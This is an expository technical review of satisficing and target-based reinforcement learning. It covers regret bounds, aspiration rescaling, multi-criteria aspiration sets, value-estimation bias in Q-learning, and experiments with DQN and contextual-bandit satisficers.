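SAT-RL never stops exploring if ℵ is too high. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, solves this problem in much the same way as SAT-UCB does for bandits. It replaces step 4 with a period of UCRL2, and the minimum length of these periods grows eightfold each time. If the target is unattainable, SAT-UCRL's ordinary regret is within a constant of UCRL2's bounds, which include a logarithmic bound as well as the √T one.

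If the target ℵ is below the best policy's average reward, SAT-UCRL's satisficing regret is constant. However, the proof relies on UCRL2 playing for long enough to find an optimal policy, so the constant depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, even when both meet the target. A satisficer shouldn't need to tell those two apart, so a better proof may remove this dependence. If ℵ equals the best average reward, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner can't guarantee constant satisficing regret.

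When the target ℵ is attainable, an agent that can fall back on a maximiser may still settle on any policy that meets ℵ, even if a better one exists, and its ordinary regret then grows in proportion to T. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off in general, because one that reliably approaches the optimum has to keep testing inferior options, some of which are below ℵ.

Ortner wants to study algorithms that repeatedly satisfice and raise the target until they approach the optimum. He doesn't expect better theoretical guarantees, because the limits on maximisers would still apply, but he hopes for better performance in practice.

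### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

Suppose an agent must choose between two one-way doors. Each step earns 0.8 behind one door and 0.2 behind the other. If ℵ = 0.6 and nothing indicates which door is which, any agent chooses wrongly half the time and then falls 0.4 short of ℵ at every step. The expected satisficing regret therefore grows by 0.2 per step indefinitely, even though a good enough policy exists.

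SAT-RL would never finish its first step in this case, since it can't get back to try the other door. The theorem excludes the case by requiring a finite diameter. Maximisers such as UCRL2 need the same assumption, so satisficing neither helps nor particularly hurts.

A mistake that is merely slow to undo can have nearly the same effect. If a robot that falls down the stairs needs a million steps to get back, D is at least a million and D^(7/2) is at least 10²¹. SAT-RL makes such falls certain, because it tries every action in every state, including at the top of the stairs, at least S + 1 times before it checks whether any policy is good enough. With 4 actions and 100 states, that is at least 40,400 trials.

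This poorly matches the intuition behind satisficing, that an agent with a safe, adequate routine can leave other options alone. Michel observes that if the first option a learner tries is already good enough, it may not need to explore further. Regret bounds don't reflect this because they describe the worst case, in which the learner has to explore everything. The proven benefit of a target is that the amount of exploration stops growing, but that exploration still includes every option. Ortner proposes looking for other performance measures that depend on features of the problem instead of the number of states and actions.

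### Large state spaces and the cost of planning

The bound grows with the square of the number of states, and SAT-RL needs the full list of states before it starts. A machine with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has 10¹⁰ states, and the square of that is 10²⁰. Continuous readings give infinitely many states, so the agent can't try every action in each one. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner think it is feasible to develop an algorithm that works only with the states it has discovered. Ortner leaves continuous states to later research.

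SAT-RL also doesn't reduce planning, because it satisfices only in deciding when to explore. In step 2 of every episode, it computes the optimal policy of its estimated model. Simon originally objected to maximising because people can't carry out the computations it requires, and SAT-RL still carries them out.

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner mention a shortcut for value iteration, a standard planning method that improves a policy in small steps and gives an upper limit on its remaining error. The agent could stop iterating as soon as the policy's estimated average reward, minus this limit, is above ℵ.

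If the agent stops planning at the first policy whose estimated average exceeds ℵ, the true average may be below ℵ. Suppose the model's estimates can be off by 0.05 and ℵ = 0.6. A policy with an estimated average of 0.7 has a true average of at least 0.65, but one with an estimate of 0.61 could have a true average of 0.56. Ortner expects that planners could find good enough policies much faster than optimal ones in large MDPs, but he says it is still unclear how to weigh the saved computation against the added regret.

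### Learning a simpler model

An agent can also explore less by ignoring parts of the environment that hardly affect its choices. Lu and colleagues explain that identifying a complex environment can require infinitely many bits, while learning a chosen target may take only finitely many. Here "target" means what the agent tries to learn, such as a good policy, and not a reward level like ℵ.

Arumugam and Van Roy developed this idea for MDPs in *Deciding What to Model* (2022). Their method, value-equivalent sampling, builds on posterior sampling, the MDP version of Thompson sampling. In posterior sampling, the agent samples a whole MDP from its posterior and follows that MDP's best policy for an episode. Value-equivalent sampling first compresses the sampled MDP into a simpler one with nearly the same values, then follows the simpler MDP's best policy. For example, a delivery robot could treat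 a thousand kinds of paving as one if they all take about the same time to cross, so it would need to learn only one crossing time.

The error that the compression allows acts as a tolerance for near-optimality. A larger tolerance permits a simpler model, which takes less information to learn but may lead to a worse policy. Russo and Van Roy found the same trade-off in bandits. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner note that Arumugam and Van Roy's regret bounds extend this line of bandit results and match the known bounds for posterior sampling in a special case.

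These results don't help an agent that has a fixed target. The compressed model is meant to support a policy close to the best one, however much reward the best one earns, and Ortner says the approach has little to do with satisficing in his sense. Mistakes also matter less than in SAT-RL's setting, because each episode ends after a fixed number of steps and the agent starts afresh. A fall down the stairs can spoil at most the rest of that episode. But the setting demands more of the designer, who has to supply initial beliefs that match the kinds of MDP the agent will meet, because the guarantee is an average over those beliefs.

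## Carry a target through a long episode

When the target ℵ applies to the total return of a long episode, it's hard to tell from a single reward of 3 whether the agent is on course for a total of 10.

An agent can avoid the problem by choosing a complete policy at the start and sticking to it. That is enough for a satisficing rule, which needs only one policy with an expected return of at least ℵ. An exact-target rule is harder to satisfy, because there may be no simple policy that earns exactly ℵ on average. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* proves that an agent with a correct model of its environment can still hit any target between the expected returns of the worst and best policies. In the proof, the agent chooses randomly between those two policies once, at the start. If the worst policy earns 0, the best earns 20 and ℵ = 10, the agent tosses a fair coin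 and follows the chosen policy for the whole episode.

This gives the right average, but the agent always does something extreme. If its goal were to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level, it could succeed on average by sometimes causing an ice age and sometimes a runaway greenhouse effect. To use moderate actions instead, the agent needs a way to divide its target over the steps of the episode.

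### A fixed relative target

Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, a report on an internship supervised by Jobst Heitzig, begins with a simple rule. At each step, the agent aims for a point that is a fixed fraction λ of the way from its lowest action value to its highest:

ℵ_t = min Q(s,a) + λ(max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)).

The agent chooses the lowest-valued action when λ = 0 and the highest-valued when λ = 1. If the action values are 0, 4 and 10 and λ = 0.5, the target is 5. No action is worth exactly 5, so the agent randomises between the nearest actions on either side, choosing the action worth 10 with probability 1/6 and the one worth 4 with probability 5/6.

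The rule changes Q-learning only slightly, replacing the highest action value in the next state with the value a fraction λ of the way from the lowest to the highest. Dumas reports that another intern proved the estimates converge for every λ.

In a repeated bandit, the expected return is linear in λ, so λ = 0.5 gives a return halfway between the worst and the best. This can fail when actions affect the next state. In Dumas's example, the agent first chooses between ending the episode with nothing and moving to a second state, where it can earn 0 or 20. It moves on with probability λ and then earns 20λ on average, so its expected return is 20λ², which is 5 rather than the halfway value of 10 when λ = 0.5.

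More steps make the distortion worse. If the agent had to make ten such choices in a row to earn the 20, its expected return would be 20λ¹⁰. Then λ = 0.5 would give 0.02, and the agent would need λ = 0.93 to earn 10. A designer can detect the distortion by plotting average return against λ, and can use the plot to pick the right λ, but the curve will be different for the next task.

### Subtracting the rewards already received

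The agent can instead start with a target for the whole return and reduce it as rewards come in. Dumas calls this a hard update:

ℵ_{t+1} = (ℵ_t − r_t)/γ,

where r_t is the reward the agent has just received. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that wants 10 and earns 4 needs 6 more. With γ = 0.9, it needs 6.67.

Dumas gives two conditions for targets that change from step to step:

- **Consistency:** the current target equals the expected value of the next reward plus γ times the next target.
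- **Feasibility:** the current target lies between the lowest and highest action values in the current state.

If the targets stay consistent and feasible throughout the episode, the expected return equals the original target. Hard updates are always consistent, since the reward plus γ times the new target equals the old target, but they can make the target infeasible.

Suppose the target ℵ is 10, γ = 1, and the agent's first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In reaching one state, the agent earns 15 and can then earn nothing more. Its remaining target is −5, which it can't hit, so it ends on 15. In reaching the other, it earns 1, leaving a target of 9. It then takes an action worth 9 and ends on 10. Its average return is 12.5.

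When the target is outside the range of available action values, Dumas's algorithm picks the action whose value is closest to it. An agent that has overshot therefore takes the lowest-valued action, and one that has fallen too far behind takes the highest. As a result, an agent with a moderate target can end up minimising or maximising for the rest of an episode.

Hard updates can also produce an average that is too low. Suppose the apple shopper has a target of 2.5 apples and takes public transport, which gets it to the market with probability 2/3. There it buys one pack of three apples, because that is closest to its target. On the other trips it gets nothing, so it averages only 2 apples. To average 2.5, it would have to buy more on the successful trips.

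### Rescaling the target

Aspiration rescaling makes this correction. The agent keeps track of where its target lies within the range of returns it could still get, and aims for the same relative position in the next state. In the version with a known model, one step goes like this:

1. For the chosen action, calculate Q⁻ and Q⁺, the expected returns if the agent follows the worst or the best policy from the next state on.
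2. Calculate the target's relative position, λ = (ℵ_a − Q⁻)/(Q⁺ − Q⁻), where ℵ_a is the target for that action.
3. Take the action and observe the next state, s′. Let V⁻(s′) and V⁺(s′) be the worst and best expected returns from there.
4. Set the new target to V⁻(s′) + λ(V⁺(s′) − V⁻(s′)).

The shopper's range is 2 to 4 apples when it sets out by public transport, and 3 to 6 once it reaches the market. Its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the first range. At the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, so it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. It reaches the market with probability 2/3, so its overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, which matches the original target.

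This works because the agent calculates λ before it observes the next state, so λ is the same for every state it might reach. The average of r + γV⁻(s′) over those states is Q⁻, and the average of r + γV⁺(s′) is Q⁺. The average of r plus γ times the new target is therefore Q⁻ + λ(Q⁺ − Q⁻), which is ℵ_a. Applying the same argument backwards from the end of the episode shows that the expected return equals the original target. The proof in *Aspiration-based designs 2* assumes a correct model with finitely many states, none of which the agent can visit twice.

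If the values are wrong, λ is wrong too. Suppose the shopper believes that public transport always reaches the market. It will then think the range is 3 to 6, so with a target of 3 it will set λ = 0 and buy one pack. It expects three apples but gets two on average. A maximiser with the same false belief would still correctly buy two packs at the market.

Dumas also shows that the limits can come from behaviour less extreme than the very worst and best. A designer could use the values of agents with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, which would keep the target away from the extremes. Since these limits don't depend on ℵ, the designer could train them once and then change the target freely. But if a target is outside the limits, the agent can only get as close to it as they allow.

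### Several criteria at once

Many goals involve more than one quantity. In an example from Dima and colleagues, a shopper has to buy ten pieces of fruit, either apples or oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent has to track apples, oranges and cost. The designer describes the goal as an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of average totals. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

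With one quantity, the attainable averages form an interval between the results of two policies. With d quantities, they form a many-sided shape that may have a huge number of corners. Dima and colleagues replace this shape with a simpler one inside it, a simplex, which is a triangle for two quantities and a tetrahedron for three. Its corners are the expected totals of d + 1 reference policies they choose, and every point in it is a weighted average of those corners.

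For example, suppose a shopper wants an average of three apples for €4. The reference policies are to buy nothing, buy six apples at a cheap stall for an average of €6, or buy six at an expensive stall for an average of €12. Weighting these policies by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 gives three apples for €4. When the shopper arrives, there may be a sale, in which case six apples cost €3 at the cheap stall and €9 at the expensive one. Otherwise they cost €9 and €15. Applying the same weights to the new prices gives a target of three apples for €2.50 during a sale and €5.50 otherwise. If sales happen half the time, the average cost is still €4. The weights serve the same purpose as λ does for a single quantity.

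The full algorithm carries a set from step to step instead of a point:

1. Choose one candidate action freely from all available actions. For each reference policy, choose another candidate that can pull the average towards that policy's totals.
2. For each candidate, shift the aspiration set towards the totals that action can achieve, and shrink it if necessary, until it fits inside the action's simplex.
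3. Find probabilities for the candidates so that the average of their sets lies inside the current aspiration set. Give the freely chosen candidate as much probability as possible.
4. Draw an action and observe the next state. Move the centre of the action's set using the weights, and shrink the set again if it doesn't fit inside the new state's simplex.

The free choice in the first step lets a designer add other criteria, such as avoiding side effects, while keeping the guarantee on the averages. Shrinking the sets more slowly leaves the agent more options later in the episode, but shrinking them faster lets it give more probability to the free choice now. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that reduces the set's volume by equal amounts until it is a single point at the end.

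They prove that if the first simplex overlaps the aspiration set, the agent's expected totals will fall inside that set. They also prove that suitable reference policies exist whenever the goal is attainable. As with a single quantity, the agent needs a correct model with finitely many states and no way to return to an earlier state.

The computation before an episode grows in proportion to the number of combinations of state, action and next state. After that, the computation per step doesn't depend on the number of states. It grows with the number of actions and, if the aspiration set is itself a simplex, with d⁴, where d is the number of quantities. Going from two quantities to four therefore multiplies this bound by 16.

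The number of attempts needed to find the reference policies is less certain. In each attempt, the algorithm picks a direction and computes a policy whose expected totals lie roughly in that direction from a chosen target point. It repeats this until the policies' expected totals surround the point. In simulations with small random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d, the number of quantities. Dima and colleagues conjecture that this holds more widely but couldn't prove it. If the policies' totals were spread evenly in all directions, the average would be 2d + 1 attempts, or seven for three quantities.

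### What an average leaves out

All these guarantees apply to the average over many episodes. The table shows individual outcomes for the two single-quantity examples above. In the first example, we assume the agent can also earn 0 instead of 9 after its reward of 1, so that an average of 10 is attainable.

| Example and method | Possible totals | Average | Chance of a total below ℵ |
|---|---|---|---|
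| ℵ = 10, hard update | 15 (50%), 10 (50%) | 12.5 | 0% |
| ℵ = 10, rescaling | 15 (50%), 10 (22%), 1 (28%) | 10 | 28% |
| ℵ = 2.5, hard update | 3 (67%), 0 (33%) | 2 | 33% |
| ℵ = 2.5, rescaling | 6 (17%), 3 (50%), 0 (33%) | 2.5 | 33% |

In the first example, rescaling gets the average right by making some episodes much worse. The agent can't give back the reward of 15, so it sometimes gives up a reward of 9 in the other state. This might be fine for a household that stores apples, because a surplus one week can cover a shortage the next, but it makes no sense for a patient who needs a certain dose each day.

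Some of the spread is avoidable. Suppose an agent has a target of exactly one apple and can buy zero or one on each of two days. If it rescales its target for each action as well as for each new state, it buys an apple with probability 1/2 each day, and ends up with zero, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Over 100 days with a target of 50, the same method would give a standard deviation of five apples. The algorithm in *Aspiration-based designs 2* avoids this by leaving the target unchanged for any action whose range contains it. If the agent buys nothing on the first day, its target is still one apple, so it buys one on the second.

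Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent use its remaining freedom in choosing actions to reduce the spread further. The variance of the total can be calculated step by step, much like its average, but only if the agent's later choices are known. Preferring actions whose own aspiration sets stay close to the current one takes less computation. Neither method removes the spread that comes from the environment itself.

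An expected cost that is acceptable at the start of an episode can also become unacceptable later. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) give the example of a robot whose collision risk is low on average when it sets out but high once it reaches a crowded area. They require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every sequence of events that can occur.

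To meet such limits, an agent may need to remember how it reached its current state. In one of their examples, two starting states lead to the same third state. There, the agent can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or an action with neither. The limit on future cost is 0 in the first starting state and 1 in the second. A policy that depends only on the current state must always forgo the reward to avoid breaking the first limit. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take the reward whenever the episode began in the second.

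Gan and Mandal's agent carries a single target for future reward and cost, which it updates after each step, because storing every possible history would be impractical. They prove that this is enough to find a nearly optimal policy that breaks each limit by at most a small amount, and that for a fixed γ the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding even a roughly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for that is unlikely to exist.

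### How errors build up

Suppose an agent's calculations are off by 0.1 at each step, always in the same direction. Without discounting, its expected return will be off by 1 after ten steps and by 100 after a thousand. Discounting with γ = 0.99 limits the total to 10. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel, and a thousand of them typically add up to about 3 without discounting.

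Hard updates are less vulnerable than rescaling because they use the rewards the agent actually receives. If the agent expected 1 and got 1.1, its remaining target falls by 1.1, so it can correct the error later. Rescaling can't make this correction because it never compares the received reward with the predicted one. In Dumas's experiments with neural networks, hard updates were more stable than rescaling.

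Discounting makes late corrections harder, however. With γ = 0.9, a shortfall of 1 at the start grows to about 10 after 22 steps, because each step divides it by 0.9. If rewards are at most 1 per step, 10 is also the most discounted reward the agent can still earn. An early error left too long therefore becomes impossible to repair, even if the task never ends. A designer can monitor this by recording how often the remaining target rises above or falls below the feasible range.

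Gan and Mandal show how quickly the required precision increases with the horizon. Their algorithm uses a grid to approximate the region of attainable reward and cost combinations. It keeps every new target inside this approximate region and accepts an error of up to ξ per step, because if each step had to match its target exactly, the targets could drift further and further outside the attainable region. The total error is at most ξ/(1 − γ).

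To keep the total error below 0.1, ξ must be 0.01 for γ = 0.9 and 0.001 for γ = 0.99. The range of returns is also ten times as wide for γ = 0.99. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, the number of grid points per state therefore rises from about 4 million to 40 billion. Adding a second type of cost at γ = 0.9 raises the number from about 4 million to 8 billion. Their code avoids checking every point by searching directly for the corners of the region, but the instance they present has only four states and five actions.

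### When the agent only needs at least the target

A satisficing rule avoids the problems that come from overshooting. In the example with ℵ = 10, hard updates give a total of 15 or 10, which is a failure for an exact-target rule, but either total is enough for a satisficer. A satisficer never has to give up reward to lower its average, know the worst it could do, or mix actions to hit a precise value. Only overestimates of its returns matter, since an agent that underestimates them merely earns more than it needs.

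An agent with hard updates can still fall short of its target after bad luck. The shopper with hard updates averages 2 apples when it needs at least 2.5, because it treats a single pack as enough whenever it reaches the market. Rescaling would raise its target there to 3.75. A satisficer could then buy two packs every time, for an average of 4.

Dima and colleagues' algorithm can start with a satisficing goal but doesn't always preserve it. Suppose the best possible average is 10 and the aspiration set is everything from 6 to 10. The agent takes an action that leads with equal probability to a poor state, where the possible averages range from 0 to 4, or a rich one, where they range from 0 to 16. Shifting and shrinking the set gives targets of 2.4 to 4 in the poor state and 10.8 to 14.8 in the rich one. The agent now has an upper limit of 14.8 in the rich state, although the designer never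 wanted one. If the goal involves only one quantity, the designer can avoid this by rescaling both ends of the interval, which gives a target of 9.6 to 16 in the rich state.

If each episode has to succeed on its own, the designer can maximize the chance that the total reward exceeds ℵ. Subtracting past rewards from the target is then exactly right, as *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) proves for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The best policy needs only the time, the current state and the remaining target as inputs. Suppose that on the last step an agent can take a certain reward of 4 or a 50% chance of 10. It should take the 4 if the remaining target is 3, but gamble if it is 8. An agent with this goal therefore takes more risks when it is behind, which may be undesirable where falling far short is worse than narrowly missing the target.

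A satisficer that only needs a good enough average doesn't need to carry a target through the episode. It can follow the best policy it knows from start to finish, and it will succeed if ℵ is attainable and the agent's values are exact. But the agent is then maximising, which exact targets are meant to prevent.

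## Replace exact averages with neural-network estimates

Suppose an agent can take two actions worth 4 and 8, and its neural network estimates their values at 2 and 4. A maximiser correctly takes the second action. An exact-target rule with ℵ = 4 should take the first, but it also takes the second, because its estimated value is 4, and so earns twice its target. The maximiser still chooses correctly because it only needs the network to rank the actions correctly, whereas the exact-target rule needs accurate values.

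Halbig's *Reinforcement Learning Targeting Arbitrary Expected Rewards* describes a DQN that would make this mistake. The DQN picks the action whose estimated return is closest to a target, which the training program draws at random for each episode.

With ℵ = 6, the same two actions give these results:

| Rule | Correct estimates (4 and 8) | Half the true values (2 and 4) | Double the true values (8 and 16) |
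|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Earns 8 | Earns 8 | Earns 8 |
| Satisficing | Accepts the second action and earns 8 | Finds no action good enough | Accepts either action, so it may earn only 4 |
| Exact-target | Mixes the actions and averages 6 | Takes the second action and earns 8 | Takes the first action and earns 4 |

A network's errors differ from state to state and change during training, so no single correction to ℵ works for long. If every estimate were instead half the true value, the designer could halve ℵ.

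Underestimating rewards has the same effect on a satisficer as setting an unattainable target, which kept RS exploring in the simulations of Shinriki and colleagues. If the estimates were always half the true means in the three-arm bandit with means of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a target of 0.7, RS would split its pulls about 26%, 32% and 43%. It would lose about 0.17 per round indefinitely, even though the third arm meets the target.

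A satisficer settles too early when its estimates are too high. In a bandit, the learner corrects this mistake as it keeps playing the arm and the arm's average falls. Q-learning corrects it less reliably, since each new estimate depends partly on other estimates, which may also be too high.

### Why estimates come out too high or too low

Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so it averages 5.5, which is 0.5 too high. Q-learning updates the current estimate using the highest estimate in the next state, so it tends to overestimate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which high values spread backwards to earlier actions. If every step added 0.5 and nothing corrected it, the overestimate would grow to about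 50 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, calculate how slowly this bias shrinks. In their example, an action leads to a choice between k further actions with the same mean reward. If the rewards have standard deviation σ and the agent has tried each of the k actions N times, its estimate for the first action is too high by at least

γσ√(log k / (πN log 2)).

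For ten actions with σ = 1 and N = 25, that is about 0.2. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

Döring and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every value doesn't affect a maximiser's choices, but uneven overestimation can. For example, if the agent must first choose between a side with slightly positive rewards and a side with slightly negative but much noisier ones, the noise can make the worse side look better. A target rule is vulnerable to both even and uneven errors.

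The usual remedy for overestimation, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, one to pick the best next action and the other to value it. This can make the estimates too low. Suppose the next actions are worth 4 and 8, and noise makes the first set pick the wrong one a quarter of the time. Even if the second set is accurate, its values for the chosen actions average 7 instead of 8. Döring and colleagues say the underestimation is sometimes severe. According to *Deep Double Q-learning*, the common neural version, Double DQN, only partly adopts this method and still overestimates to some extent.

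The direction of the error depends on the algorithm. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) ran experiments with large numbers of actions, in which double Q-learning and one related method underestimated values while the other standard methods overestimated them. The paper also proposes a method with a setting that moves the bias from negative to positive, and the best value of that setting rises roughly in line with the number of actions. Changing the learning algorithm or giving the agent more actions may therefore push estimates across ℵ without changing any action's true value.

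Learning from a fixed dataset can distort values further. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deliberately lowers the values of actions that the data don't support. *RankQ* (2026) finds that CQL's values can be several orders of magnitude larger than those of other methods after the same amount of training. It proposes learning from a ranking of actions, which suits a maximiser but doesn't provide the numerical values that a target rule requires. Cal-QL, a variant of CQL, may be more useful here because it stops values from falling below the value of a reference policy, whose return a designer can measure.

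Networks also tend to underestimate positive returns early in training, because their first outputs are usually close to zero and a distant reward takes many updates to affect the estimates for earlier states.

### The right actions before the right numbers

Dumas tested exact-target rules with DQN in three small environments. The first was an iterated bandit, in which the agent chooses among noisy arms for a fixed number of rounds and sees only how many rounds have passed. The others were a boat-racing gridworld and an empty grid with an exit. Dumas scaled the rewards so that the maximising policy's return was 1, so the agents did not face an unknown reward scale.

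The simplest version, LRA-DQN, aims for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. In the bandit, its return rose linearly with λ, as the theory predicts. In boat racing, the relationship looked quadratic, so λ = 0.5 would give a return roughly a quarter of the way up the range. In the empty grid, the curve was similar but noisier, and it dropped at λ = 1. LRA-DQN with λ = 1 is ordinary DQN, so the drop means the maximiser itself was unstable. Dumas hadn't had time to tune it, so the empty grid is a poor test of the target rules.

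AR-DQN uses aspiration rescaling, which preserves the target's relative position from step to step. The network has to learn three values for each action: one under the agent's own policy, one if the agent takes the best action in the next state, and one if it takes the worst. Dumas also tried hard updates, which subtract each reward from the target, and found them more stable.

A ten-round task illustrates why. Suppose the agent can earn 0 or 1 in each round, its target is 5, and it estimates every future return at half its true value, so it estimates that it can earn at most 5. With rescaling, it puts the target at the top of the range, keeps it there in every round and earns 10. With hard updates, it also takes the first reward, but then it needs only 4 more and estimates that it can earn up to 4.5. It gradually takes rewards less often and earns 5 on average.

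Dumas saw a similar problem in the iterated bandit, where low estimates made AR-DQN too pessimistic about what it could achieve. The remedy was to carry any gap between the target and the estimated value of the chosen action into the next target. If the target is 5 and the estimate is 4, the agent adds the missing 1 to its next target, after adjusting for discounting.

Early in training, when the neural-network estimates were still small, the agents took the arms with the highest rewards at the start of each episode and overshot their targets. They later learned to avoid reward near the end of the episode, which brought the average return down to about ℵ. A designer who looked only at average returns would think the method had worked, although the agents were maximising for part of each episode.

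Dumas then varied a setting ρ that mixes the two methods, from pure hard updates at 0 to rescaling at 1. Dumas scored each value of ρ by the typical distance between return and target over ten targets. A low ρ was needed to keep this distance small.

The clearest evidence comes from LRAR-DQN, which trains two LRA agents separately and uses their values as the lower and upper limits for rescaling. After 100,000 steps in boat racing and the bandit, both agents had settled on their final policies but still underestimated their returns. Training for 1 million steps improved the results with rescaling enough to match those with hard updates, which did not change.

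The networks learned which actions to take long before they could estimate the values of those actions accurately. For a maximiser, 100,000 steps would have been enough. Training usually stops when the policy no longer improves, which would be too early for a rule that depends on exact values.

LRAR-DQN did badly in the empty grid. Dumas suggested that the two agents may have learned about different parts of the grid, because one mostly stayed in the top-left corner while the other headed for the exit. Each would then have had little data about the states the other visited, so the range between their values would mean little. Dumas proposed training both agents on the states the combined agent visits, but hadn't tested this.

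The work was a two-month internship project and covered only exact targets, so it provides little evidence about how a satisficing rule would perform, since satisficing allows overshooting. But a satisficer that stops exploring only when an estimate reaches ℵ would have the same trouble with slow-growing values.

### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a list of features before each choice, and the arms' mean rewards depend on those features. For example, the best advertisement may depend on the visitor's age. The learner needs a fitted model because it may never see the same features twice. But its choices don't affect later situations, so it doesn't have to compute estimates from other estimates. This makes contextual bandits a good way to test approximation by itself.

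*Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (Minami, Kono and Takahashi, 2021) adapts RS to this setting with an algorithm called LinRS. LinRS predicts each arm's reward with a linear model. A second model predicts how often the agent would choose each arm in a situation like the current one, and this prediction replaces the arm's share of past pulls.

They first tested LinRS on artificial data with 8 arms and 128 features, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 steps. They kept only situations where exactly one arm's expected reward exceeded the target, and built separate datasets for targets of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Since only the best arm exceeds the target, satisficing again amounts to maximising with extra information.

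LinRS had lower regret than linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling on two of the three datasets. But the target that should have been ideal wasn't always the best. Minami and colleagues also tried slightly lower targets because they expected the linear model to underestimate some good arms. On the datasets for 0.7 and 0.9, the agent switched to exploitation sooner with a lower target, which they attributed to approximation error. The best target ℵ therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a designer can only find it by tuning.

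A single target may also suit some situations but not others. In the Mushroom dataset, the learner decides whether to eat a mushroom after seeing its features. Eating an edible one earns 5, eating a poisonous one earns −15 on average, and leaving either kind earns 0. Minami and colleagues set ℵ = 4. The learner can reach that target with edible mushrooms, but its best average reward is 0 for the 48% that are poisonous. With exact averages, RS would keep exploring indefinitely and eat about 17% of the poisonous mushrooms. LinRS beat linear UCB on this dataset, but it outperformed linear Thompson sampling only in the early steps.

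In another dataset, Jester, the learner recommends one of eight jokes based on a user's ratings of 32 others. Every algorithm failed on this task, with regret that grew linearly. Minami and colleagues attribute this to weak links between the features and the rewards, and a satisficing rule can't help if the model can't tell which options are good.

Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, replaced the linear model with a small neural network. They compared the resulting algorithm, NeuralRS, with its direct linear predecessor, RegLinRS, and with neural and linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. The tests used an artificial dataset with 4 arms and 64 features, and the Statlog-Shuttle dataset, in which the learner classifies sensor readings from a space shuttle. Each result is the average of 100 runs of 10,000 steps.

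NeuralRS had the lowest regret on both datasets. Its lead over RegLinRS was especially large on the shuttle data, where the relationship between features and rewards may not be linear.

However, these tests left a lot of room for estimation error. Ito and colleagues used a target of 0.65, so if a correct classification earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, only the correct class is good enough. The network could underestimate the correct class's value by up to 0.35, or overestimate a wrong class's value by almost 0.65, and the estimate would still fall on the right side of the target. If the options were worth 0.64 and 0.66, errors that large would make the target useless for telling them apart.

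Ito and colleagues also compared four replacements for an arm's share of past pulls:

- **Nearest neighbours:** the shares of each arm among the most similar past situations.
- **Clusters:** an estimate based on a few reference points for each arm.
- **Plain share:** the arm's share of all pulls, whatever the features.
- **Network output:** the probability of choosing each arm according to the network.

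Nearest neighbours gave the lowest regret on both datasets, and network output the highest. The plain share did well on the artificial data but worse than nearest neighbours and clusters on the shuttle data. Ito and colleagues attribute network output's poor result to its instability early on, when the network has few samples. An agent that uses the same untrained network to estimate how much it knows doesn't get independent evidence from it.

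The main comparison used the best-performing replacement, which gives NeuralRS an advantage because the best of four versions, chosen on the same data, will tend to look better than it would on new data. Clusters may still be the practical choice for large problems, because the agent doesn't have to search through its past situations.

### RS²: clusters in place of counts

Tsuboya and colleagues extended RS from contextual bandits to tasks with many steps. Their agent, RS², is the DQN adaptation discussed earlier as a way to restart exploration. It needs a substitute for RS's counts because an agent with continuous observations almost never returns to exactly the same state.

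RS² estimates how familiar each action is in four steps:

1. Take the activations of the network's last hidden layer as a description of the current state.
2. Measure the distance from this description to three reference points for each action. The points summarise states in which the agent took that action.
3. Multiply the action's recent count by the average of one divided by each distance.
4. Convert the results into shares that add up to 1 with the softmax function, which makes each share proportional to e raised to the result.

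Suppose the agent has taken two actions equally often, with a recent count of 6 each. The current state is at distance 1 from all of the first action's reference points and at distance 3 from all of the second's. Dividing each count by its distance gives 6 and 2, which softmax turns into shares of 98% and 2%. Dividing by the total instead would give 75% and 25%, so softmax exaggerates a difference that RS would treat as moderate.

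The counts also have a different meaning in RS², because it multiplies them by 0.9 as it goes. If it does this at every step, their total can never exceed about 10. The proof of finite regret for RS relies on counts that keep growing, so it doesn't apply to RS². The reference points can also go out of date, because the hidden layer changes as the network learns.

RS² sets a target for each state with the formula

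ℵ(s) = wℵ_G + (1 − w) max Q(s,a),

where ℵ_G is the target for the whole episode. The weight w is the fraction by which the average return over the last 100 episodes falls short of ℵ_G, or zero if it doesn't. If no action's estimated value exceeds ℵ(s), the agent assigns each action a desired share that is inversely proportional to its gap from ℵ(s). It then favours actions that it has recently taken less often than that.

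This design avoids some of the problems in Dumas's experiments. The agent computes its average return from rewards it has received, so bad estimates don't directly affect its judgement of whether it is doing well enough. Once the average reaches ℵ_G, w is zero, the state's target equals the highest estimated value, and the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly.

Before that, the sizes of the estimated values still matter. Suppose ℵ_G is 195, the average return is 150, and two actions have estimated values of 150 and 140. The target for the state is then about 160, and the desired shares of the two actions are 66% and 34%. If the network's estimates were a third of those values, the target would be about 83 and the desired shares would be 52% and 48%. The agent would explore almost at random even though it ranked the actions correctly.

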